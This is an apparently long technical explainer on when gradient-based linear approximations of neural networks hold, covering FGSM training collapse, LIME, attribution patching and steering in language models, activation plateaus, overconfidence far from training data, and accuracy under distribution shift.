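where h⊥ is the part of Hv/‖∇ℓ‖ at right angles to the gradient. A drop in alignment is thus a sign of curvature, and it grows with the square of the step, as the error of the linear prediction does.

Not every network trained with FGSM collapses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at radii of 2/255 and 4/255. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that a network that had already had ordinary training stayed stable under FGSM fine-tuning at radii below 16/255 or 24/255, depending on which weights were adjusted, while a network trained from scratch collapsed at 8/255.

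### Training for local linearity

If curvature is the problem, engineers can train the network to reduce it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds to the loss a penalty proportional to 1 minus the gradient alignment. With this penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 didn't collapse at any radius they tried, up to 32/255, or when they extended training to 200 epochs. GradAlign made training about three times slower.

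GradAlign is still competitive but no longer the best method. Pan's comparison takes its figures for earlier methods from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) and uses AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, GradAlign averages 48.0% accuracy, plain multi-step training averages 44.3%, and a multi-step version that also averages the weights over time reaches 50.5%. ELLE, another method that penalises departures from linearity, averages 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points. This wide spread suggests that at least one run collapsed and that penalising curvature doesn't always prevent collapse.

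Enforcing linearity does not make a network safe. It makes the FGSM result more trustworthy but doesn't improve it, and attacks still defeat the GradAlign networks on about half of the pictures. The penalty also applies only within the training radius. The small example is exactly linear within 3 of x = 0, but its boundary is at 3.5. Alignment is also an average over random points, so it can miss a few sharp bends. It depends only on the gradient's direction, so it would still be 1 if the gradient became ten times larger without turning.

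### Linear explanations near a boundary

Some methods explain a network's decision by fitting a linear formula to its outputs instead of taking the gradient at a point. The best known, LIME, generates random variations of the input, runs the network on them, and fits the formula to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the input. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For example, a large coefficient for income suggests that income mattered to a decision about a loan.

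The slope of such a fit can differ from the network's slope at every input. In the small example, suppose an evaluator samples x evenly between 2.5 and 3.5, where every input is safe. The best-fitting line has a slope of −1, although the true slope is 0 on one side of the bend and −2 on the other. The line crosses zero at 3.75, so using it to locate the boundary would wrongly classify inputs between 3.5 and 3.75 as safe.

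Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured how the error of LIME's fit depends on the neighbourhood's width. The figures below are for a neural network that classifies wines from 13 measurements. The outputs are probabilities, so always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5.

| Width of neighbourhood | LIME | Linear fit, better sampling | Piecewise linear fit |
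|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

At its default width, LIME does about as well as a constant guess. Using a straight line accounts for only part of the error. At the largest width, fitting a line to samples drawn directly from the neighbourhood (third column) removes more than half of the error, and allowing the fit to bend removes a good part of the rest. The error doesn't always grow with width. For a simpler classifier of liver patients, it fell from 0.449 at width 0.3 to 0.023 at width 4, perhaps because that classifier's output is nearly constant over most of the larger region.

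If the input is far from the boundary, all the samples from a narrow neighbourhood fall on one side, and many different lines fit them equally well. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) samples the boundary instead. From each point near the input, it uses an adversarial attack to find a close point with a different answer, then a second attack to get back to the original answer. The two resulting points lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and *ABLE* fits the linear model to many such pairs.

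Over 18 networks, this model accounted for an average of 91% of the variation in the network's outputs, and LIME for 50%. These figures are not directly comparable, because each method was scored on samples from its own kind of neighbourhood. A linear model of the boundary also assumes that the boundary is nearly flat in the region being modelled. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary checked this by following straight lines between pairs of boundary points. If the boundary were flat, the two classes would have equal scores along each line, but in their network the scores varied widely.

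### A procedure for measuring the range

An evaluator can find out how far the approximation holds around a given input by comparing predicted and actual changes at growing distances.

1. Choose the output that defines acceptable behaviour, a way of measuring distance, and a tolerance for the error. The tolerance should be well below the margin.
2. Compute the output and the gradient at the input.
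3. At a series of growing radii, run the network on changes in many random directions and record the error e(δ) for each.
4. At the same radii, search for the change with the largest error. PGD works for this, with e(δ) in place of the loss.
5. Report the smallest radius at which the error passes the tolerance, separately for random and worst-case directions, and repeat for many inputs.

The tolerance has to be smaller than the margin because the approximation can miss a failure if its error is as large as the margin. At x = 0 in the small example, the predicted output is 1 everywhere, and the error reaches 1 exactly at the boundary. *Neural Expansion* proves more generally that if the margin is q and the error stays below E all along a line, the boundary in that direction is at least (q − E)/s away, where s measures how fast the outputs change along the line at x.

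Here are the results for the small example with a tolerance of 0.1.

| Input x | Predicted distance to boundary | Radius at which the error passes 0.1 | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 3.05 | 3.5 |
| 2.9 | infinite | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.5 |

The predicted distance to the boundary is correct when it is shorter than the measured radius of the linear approximation, but unreliable when it is longer. If the predicted distance is infinite and the radius is 0.15, the gradient supports no conclusion beyond 0.15, and the evaluator still hasn't found the boundary.

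Both kinds of direction are necessary. In a picture with 3,072 values, a random direction typically has only about 2% of its length along any given direction, including the gradient, so random changes rarely meet the sharpest bends. But they take little compute to test and show how the network responds to ordinary noise. The radii should be closely spaced, because Teymourian and colleagues' network failed at 2/255 and passed at 6/255.

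The worst-case search can miss the largest error, so the radius it gives is an upper bound on the true range. For a ReLU network, the distance to the nearest face is a lower bound. At x = 0 in the small example, the lower bound is 3 and the upper bound is 3.05, but in a large network the gap may be wide. A language model's input is text, which can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, so evaluators make the same comparison on the model's internal activations.

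## Checking linear shortcuts inside language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, the list has 4,096 entries. Each layer adds to these numbers through attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and neurons, which process one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token. The numbers in the residual stream, and all the others the model computes between input and output, are called activations.

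Evaluators change activations to find out which parts of a model produce a behaviour, and developers do so to alter the behaviour. They often use a gradient to predict the effect of a change, as do some methods for estimating how often rare outputs occur. These predictions depend on the local linear approximation holding for changes inside the network, and those changes are often large.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

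Activation patching measures how much one component contributes to an output. The evaluator runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a name, then runs it on the first input again while substituting one activation from the second. Let M be the output of interest, for instance the log-probability of a particular next word. If a is the original activation and a + δ the replacement, the effect of the patch is

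Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

This is a direct measurement, and nothing in it assumes linearity. But every component needs its own run for every pair of inputs, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and more than 400,000 neurons. Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, replaces those runs with the linear estimate

Δ̂ = ∇M·δ,

where ∇M is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. One gradient calculation gives estimates for all the components at once.

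Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of this estimate into two parts. With H now standing for the second derivatives of M with respect to the activation,

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

As with changes to an input, when the patch δ is small, most of the linear estimate's error comes from half the curvature along the patch, ½δᵀHδ, because the remaining error shrinks with the cube of the patch's length. An evaluator can compute δᵀHδ without the full matrix H by differentiating the gradient once more in the direction δ, which takes one further gradient calculation per component.

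Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the curvature part with the estimate itself:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|).

Their second-order correction adds the curvature part to the estimate, giving Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Suppose the linear estimate is 0.4 and δᵀHδ is −0.6. The score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the error is probably about three quarters of the estimate. The corrected estimate is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the component matters much less than the linear estimate implies. If the remainder is zero, applying only a fraction t of the patch has an effect of 0.4t − 0.3t².

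| Fraction of the patch | Linear estimate | Actual effect | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.037 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.75 |

The full patch has a smaller effect than half of it, but an evaluator who tried only a tenth of the patch would conclude that the linear estimate works well.

### How large the errors are

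Some earlier corrections to linear estimates dealt with nonlinearity at the patched component, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). A correction based on local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. An evaluator can't judge a linear estimate by looking at the component alone, because the change to an activation passes through all the later layers, and their nonlinearities determine most of the error.

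The next table gives some of the results. The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, and the second input swaps the names. In the fact task, the second input replaces one of the original tokens with a random one. The five-step version divides the patch into five parts and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each.

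| Model and task | Linear estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction cut the error by 82% in the name task but by only 8% in the fact task. On the smaller Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, because the patches were so long that the remainder outweighed the curvature term. More steps should help in such cases, since the bound on the remainder falls with the square of the number of steps, but they hardly helped in the fact task. A sharp jump along the patch would explain this, because a few widely spaced gradients can miss it.

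On models of this size, the correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task, whereas averaging the gradient over ten points along every patch would have taken about 25 GPU-days.

The reliability score is more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for deciding which are wrong. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct. Many of the score's errors involved components whose activations barely changed. Zhang and Wang sorted components into quarters by the size of the change. In each of the upper three quarters, the score ranked a bad estimate above a good one more than 97% of the time in every model they checked.

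An attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect in the name task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised its rank to 12th.

The errors also follow patterns that an evaluator can use. In an illustration on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On the same prompt, many components' errors had the same sign, and a given component tended to err in the same way across prompts.

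One method measures a small sample of components exactly and shifts the estimates for unmeasured components by the median error in the sample. It uses the remaining computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to measure the components with the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many prompts in a factual task, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error. A shift doesn't correct a component whose error is large but changes sign from prompt to prompt, so the evaluator has to measure that component directly.

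Linear estimates sometimes carry almost no information, which leaves little to correct. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched layers in the part of each model that generates movements. M was the error in the predicted movement. The linear estimates followed the true effects closely in GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946), but in π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

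For reversed directions, the gradient estimates at several layers of π0.5 were close to zero or slightly positive, while the true effects were strongly negative. An evaluator who relied on the gradient would have got both the size and the sign wrong for a change that can reverse what the robot should do. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify the cause.

### Steering and its linear range

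Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations at some layer while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv.

Developers usually compute v as the average difference between the model's activations on two sets of examples, such as cheerful and gloomy sentences. The method needs no retraining. Its usual justification is that v represents a concept, so adding twice as much of v should have twice the effect.

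*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* (2026) gives a formula for how far this proportionality extends. Let g, c and q be the first, second and third derivatives of the model's prediction loss along v. The proportional range ends at the strength α for which

½|c|α + ⅙|q|α² = τ|g|,

where the tolerance τ is the largest acceptable ratio of the higher-order terms to the linear one. In the invented patch above, g is 0.4, c is −0.6 and q is 0. With τ = 0.5, the range ends at two thirds of the patch.

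The study compared this formula with measured ranges in eight models of up to 3 billion parameters, using 120 inputs per model and seven ways of finding a direction. The correlation between predicted and measured ranges was 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model. At a strength of 1, a common choice, the response failed the test for linearity on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method. A strength of 1 is a larger push when v is longer, so the 92% reflects common practice and is not a fixed limit. Attribution patching captured only 23% to 47% of the true effect.

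Steering can still work outside the proportional range. One benchmark requires a model to lose specific dangerous knowledge while keeping its general abilities. The standard steering strength for this task succeeded, even though it was 3 to 54 times the calculated range, depending on the tolerance. When the study set the strength by the formula, the model kept more of the dangerous knowledge and lost more of its general ability than the benchmark allows. The formula limits what a developer can infer from the gradient, but the best strength may lie well beyond that limit, where a developer can find it only by trial.

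The direction of a steering vector matters as well as its strength. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in which the loss curves most sharply as the steering vector changes. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four behaviours, at three layers each. In each of these 36 conditions they took the 15 sharpest directions, which contained only 1% to 5% of the steering vector's squared length. Steering with only the part of the vector in those directions reversed the intended effect on 53% to 100% of inputs. The rate was 60% to 88% when the aim was a positive tone, and covered the full range when the aim was honest disagreement with a user's misconception.

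Azizi and colleagues' explanation is that later layers amplify sharp directions strongly, and differently for each input. Removing the sharp component left the steering vector almost unchanged (cosine above 0.97) but reduced the curvature along it by a median factor of 4. The resulting vector produced better text than the original in all 25 conditions they compared. Some of the reversals are weak, since a rate of 53% is close to chance. The complete vector also pointed the wrong way at most layers for three of the four behaviours, so the sharp component can't be the only cause.

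Steering can also be unreliable for a reason unrelated to its strength. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered a Llama 2 chat model on 36 datasets, each for a different behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. When they don't, no single vector represents the behaviour well, and even a very small push can be in the wrong direction for a particular input.

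### Activation plateaus

Taylor terms describe a gradual departure from linearity, but in many models the output barely changes at first and then changes quickly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the last token's activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. They recorded how far the final activations had moved at 50 points along the way.

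For unrelated prompts, the curve was flat near both ends and jumped sharply in between. In one pair, both prompts described a house at the end of a street, but one ended in "very" and the other in "in", so they needed different kinds of next word. For prompts with similar meanings, the curve was close to linear. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. Models with random weights had almost linear curves.

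Researchers call the flat parts activation plateaus or stable regions. They are much larger than linear pieces. Janiak and colleagues counted hundreds or thousands of internal units that switched sign along a path with a single jump. The distance to the first bend therefore does not predict the distance to the jump.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far a plateau extends in different directions. They rotated an activation a towards a direction d without changing its length:

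a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u,

where u is a vector of length 1 along the part of d at right angles to a. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which the activations near the end of the network have moved by more than a threshold. They compared directions in pairs and set the threshold at half the largest response that both directions could reach. The angle therefore marks a point well into the rise, and some change has already taken place before it.

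For each pair, they also measured the angle for mixtures of the two directions. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles for the pure directions, and φ sets the mixture, the angle θ for the mixture approximately satisfies

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1.

With p = 2, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as the pure directions do, once each is rescaled by its own angle. A higher p means the model is more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures of them.

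In Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent was 2.30 for directions that represent concepts, such as wealth, gender or a language, and 2.02 for random directions. The concept result also held in five other models from different developers. Across models and settings, the average exponent for concept directions was between 2.24 and 2.63. The difference from 2 is consistent but has little practical effect. If two directions have equal plateau-breaking angles and the exponent is 2.3, the formula gives a sine only 5% larger for an even mixture.

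Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as a sign of error correction, in which the model suppresses meaningless disturbances but still responds to meaningful ones. They also consider other explanations, such as general robustness acquired in training. The evidence on Gemma is mixed. Janiak and colleagues mention it as an exception to their findings, while the later work, which used a different measure, has Gemma-2-9B as its main example.

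Because of plateaus, testing small perturbations can understate the effect of larger ones. On a plateau the gradient is close to zero, so the linear estimate for a patch of any length is also close to zero. If the patch ends beyond the jump, the estimate omits nearly all of its effect. The one-input network has the same shape around its bend at x = 3. An evaluator could add slight noise to a language model's activations, find that the model still refuses a request, and wrongly conclude that it would also refuse under a push as strong as those used in steering.

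### Where linear estimates are accurate

Linear estimates work well in some places. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, replaced the whole residual-stream activation of the last token after the last layer. Only a normalisation and the conversion to scores come after this point, so the patch has the same effect as replacing the whole input. They compared this effect with its linear estimate in thirteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and each model's median error over its tasks was between 0.05% and 3.8%.

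They took the gradient halfway along the patch instead of at its start, which cancels the curvature term. In the invented case, the slope at the midpoint is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, equal to the true effect. Patching single components this way would require a separate gradient calculation for each one, so attribution patching would lose most of its speed advantage.

The accuracy comes mainly from averaging rather than from using the midpoint. Most of the test sets contained every pair of inputs in both orders, and the curvature errors of the two orders largely cancel in an average. On these sets, the error of the gradient at the start of the patch was only about twice that of the gradient at the midpoint. The small errors therefore apply to averages over many pairs, and the error for a single pair may be larger.

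Tanyel and Ayvaz left a fourteenth model, Gemma-2-9B, out of these figures after seeing its results. It passes its final scores through a smooth cap, and this extra nonlinearity made the approximation less accurate. The linear theory was also less reliable for patches earlier in the network. The pair trained directions to have a large effect at 18,221 places inside six small models. At 4,894 of these, at least one trained direction had a larger effect than the linear theory's predicted maximum, mostly by changing how much later tokens drew on the patched one.

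Very small changes can produce a proportional response even deep inside a network. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added tiny random vectors to the numbers that a 1.5-billion-parameter model starts its computation with. The resulting change in the middle layers grew as the size of the added vector to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where a power of 1 would be exactly proportional. This is compatible with plateaus, because a plateau can have a slight, constant slope.

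When the same model generated text, the effect was no longer proportional. The altered and unaltered runs usually produced the same words for a while, then differed in one token and quickly diverged. The model always chose the highest-scoring token, so a small change in the scores had no visible effect until a different token scored highest. Whether a response looks linear therefore depends partly on whether the evaluator measures activations, scores or finished text.

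These experiments support using linear estimates when the change is small, when little nonlinear computation follows it, and when the evaluator needs an average over many inputs. None of these conditions determines whether an estimate will be accurate in a particular case. In GR00T N1.7, the estimates were good even though the patches were well inside the network, but the same procedure failed in π0.5.

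The evaluator can check a case by running the full patch on every component with a high reliability score, and on a random sample of the others in case the score missed something. The most important components are also worth testing at 10% and 50% of the full patch, to see whether the effects stay proportional. Steering needs the same check at the strength developers intend to use, with separate results for each input, because an average can hide inputs on which the effect is reversed.

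## Testing inputs far from the training data

A deployed network may receive inputs unlike any of its training examples, such as readings from a faulty sensor or requests in an unusual style. The evaluator can't predict the network's output on these inputs from a gradient taken at a typical input, and so has to run the network on them. There are too many kinds of unusual input to test them all, so it helps to know how networks tend to behave far from their training data.

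### Confidence along a ray

A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If fₖ(z) is the score for class k at input z, the probability of that class is

exp(fₖ(z)) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ(z)),

and the network's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%.

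Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up almost any input without limit makes a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class tend to 1. Multiplying every number in an input x by an increasing factor α moves the point αx along a straight ray away from zero.

The proof uses the shape of the linear pieces. There are finitely many, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves a piece never comes back to it. The ray therefore crosses a limited number of pieces and stays in the last one for good. In that piece every score changes at a constant rate,

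fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ·x) + aₖ,

where vₖ is the gradient of the score for class k and aₖ is a constant. The class with the largest vₖ·x ends up ahead. Its lead over any other class l is

α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ),

which grows without limit, and softmax turns an unlimited lead into a confidence of 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same gradient in any piece. In the small example, f(x) is the score for "safe" and the score for "unsafe" is fixed at 0. For all x above 3, f(x) = 7 − 2x, so the gradients differ and confidence in "unsafe" grows with x, as the theorem predicts. "Unsafe" leads by 1 at x = 4, by 5 at x = 6 and by 13 at x = 10, where the confidence is 99.9998%. Below 3, both gradients are zero, so the condition fails and the confidence in "safe" stays at 73% however low x goes. Hein and colleagues think such ties are very unlikely in a normally trained network.

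They also measured how far along the ray an input has to go before an ordinary network is 99.9% confident, by multiplying random noise images by growing factors. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Most of the resulting images contain brightness values outside the range an image file can hold, and the theorem doesn't cover inputs limited to a fixed range. But when the researchers moved each such value to the nearest permitted one, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

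Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, doesn't help, because the top score's lead over the others still grows without limit. Rejecting inputs with low confidence doesn't help either. Hein and colleagues had some success training networks to be unsure about noise images. This raised the median factor for MNIST to 3 × 10¹⁵, but for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it stayed at 9.9.

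### Straight lines outside the training range

A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its output along any ray eventually becomes a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. They trained networks on various nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs outside that range. R² was always above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect line.

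They also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, the slope at a distance t along the ray differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps, but the experiments showed the same pattern for various depths, widths and learning rates.

A ReLU network can therefore be accurate far from its training data only if the quantity it predicts is also linear there. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a network trained at town speeds would probably underestimate it at motorway speeds. The network can learn a linear function everywhere if the training data cover every direction from the origin. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, errors were much larger when one input had been constant during training or had taken values of only one sign. They point out that a set of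 photographs that shows camels only in deserts has a similar gap.

Many language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU instead of ReLU. A GELU unit's output is nearly zero for very negative inputs and nearly a straight line for very positive ones. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to compute x² between −3 and 3. The outputs of 14 networks grew without limit on both sides of this range. These networks had some units with positive input weights and some with negative ones, so different units were active on each side.

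At x = 200 and x = −200, where x² is 40,000, one of these networks output about 1,100 and 1,180. A network built from sigmoid units, which are flat at both ends, levelled off near 20 and 23. A bounded activation function therefore prevents unlimited growth, but smoothness alone does not. All these networks had a single input and no normalisation, which matters when comparing them with larger networks.

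### Drift towards a constant

Larger networks often behave in nearly the opposite way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed that as images or texts depart from the training data, the predictions move towards one constant value. This constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input, which is the c that minimises

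(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(c, yᵢ),

where y₁ to y_N are the correct answers in the training data and ℓ is the loss. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, the best constant is a probability of 10% for each class. Drifting towards it lowers the confidence.

The pattern appeared on eight datasets and with three loss functions. The shifts included sketches in place of photographs, blurred faces, and skin images from patients in other countries. Kang and colleagues measured the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs. Its score is 0.5 if it can't distinguish them and 1 if it always can. As the score rose, the network's predictions moved closer to the constant. For one dataset of product reviews, they kept only the shifted reviews that the network had classified wrongly. This choice favours their hypothesis, since wrong answers tend to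 have lower confidence anyway.

Some of the networks predicted a spread as well as a mean, and the predicted spread grew as the inputs moved further from the training data, as it would if outputs were approaching the best constant prediction. This counts against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink on unfamiliar inputs.

Kang and colleagues looked for the cause inside networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. After training, each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions, mostly those in which the activations for training inputs lie. Activations for unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so their products with the weights shrink from layer to layer, and the biases make up more of the result. When the researchers set the activation at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases remained, the output was close to the best constant.

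They also report exceptions. After an FGSM attack on MNIST digits, the activations grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant. Scattered extreme pixels moved them away from it, towards higher ages, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

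### How both results can hold

The formula for the lead, α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ), gives a rough account of both patterns. For a realistic but unfamiliar picture, α is 1 and the first term is small, so the constants largely decide the output. Along a ray, α grows until the first term outweighs any constant. Suppose (vₖ − vₗ)·x is 0.1 and the constants differ by 0.2. At α = 1 the lead is 0.3, and with two classes the confidence is 57%. At α = 100 the lead is 10.2 and the confidence is 99.996%. (The gradients and constants also change from piece to piece, which this calculation ignores.)

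Hein and colleagues' measurements on unscaled images fit the pattern Kang and colleagues described. Their ordinary MNIST network had an average confidence of 99% on digits, 65% on pictures of clothing and 46% on smoothed noise. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell less, from 95% on its own test pictures to 80% on house numbers and 83% on noise.

The architecture also affects confidence far from the training data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard size, keeps the scores bounded. The confidence then can't tend to 1 along any ray. Batch normalisation doesn't bound the scores, because it rescales by averages taken from the training data, however large the new input is. Even with bounded scores,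 confidence can be high, since a two-class network in which one score can lead the other by up to 10 can be 99.995% confident.

### Confidence as a warning

Low confidence is a reasonable warning sign for blurred, noisy or restyled inputs, but high confidence is poor evidence that an input is familiar. How well the warning works varies widely. Hein and colleagues set a confidence threshold that 95% of test pictures from a network's own dataset would pass. The threshold also let through 12% of clothing pictures for the network trained on MNIST and 78% of house-number pictures for the one trained on CIFAR-10.

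Inputs with no natural limit, such as distances, prices or sensor readings, need a different safeguard. Checking that each value lies within the training range takes little computation and doesn't depend on the network's output, but it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

Developers can also use the drift towards a constant to make a network more cautious. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, and trained networks to predict the reward for each option. With ten equally common classes, the best constant predictions are −3.5 for each class (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4)) and 0 for declining. A network that drifts towards these values declines more often, as the networks did on all four datasets in this experiment. Under strong shifts, they earned more reward than ordinary classifiers, which almost never declined.

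The drift toward a constant output is safe only if that output is safe in the situation at hand. If the same pattern holds for a steering network trained mostly on straight roads, it would tend to drive straight ahead when the view is unfamiliar, even on a bend. Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurdly large one.

### Ordinary accuracy as a predictor

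Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give considerable support for skipping shifted tests and choosing the network with the best ordinary accuracy. They trained more than 3,000 image models, from simple statistical methods to large networks, and tested each on ordinary and shifted pictures. They plotted one accuracy against the other on a scale that converts accuracies into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On many shifts the points lay close to a straight line.

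| Training pictures | Shifted test | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New pictures collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | New pictures collected in a similar way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-drawn objects | Changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
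| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training pictures moved it along the line but not off it. A high R² doesn't mean that the models perform well on shifted data, because their accuracy can fall a long way while their ranking stays the same. The evaluator also needs results on shifted data from several models to fit the line before using it to make predictions.

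The relation fails for some shifts. It was weak for CIFAR-10 pictures with added Gaussian noise (a small random change to every pixel), and weaker still for images of breast tissue. The tissue models classified samples by whether they contained a tumour, and were tested on images from a hospital that contributed no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on ordinary test images scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

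A model that relies on a shortcut can become more accurate on ordinary inputs while becoming less accurate on shifted ones. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which a shape determines the label and a colour agrees with the label by coincidence, an agreement that is reversed in the shifted test. As the agreement in training rose to 98%, training accuracy approached 99% and shifted accuracy fell to 14%, while a model that used only the shape stayed near 85% on both. Real data also contain shortcuts, although a complete reversal is the worst case.

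Some methods estimate a model's accuracy on shifted inputs from its outputs, without using labels for those inputs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail when the shift changes the balance of groups that a shortcut links to the labels. On groups without a strong shortcut, the average rank correlation between estimated and actual performance was 0.64 to 0.79. An evaluator who suspects a shortcut therefore needs labelled examples in which the shortcut does not predict the correct label.

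### From one shifted test to the next

Experiments on language models give similar reasons for caution. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained open models further on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used 128 examples from the SNLI dataset and tested the models on seven other datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs; random guessing would score 50%.

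| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ordinary test) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. An evaluator who ran only MNLI would have concluded that the model handles shifted text well. The choice of test also changes which model looks better, since OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail but trails it by 20 on PAWS.

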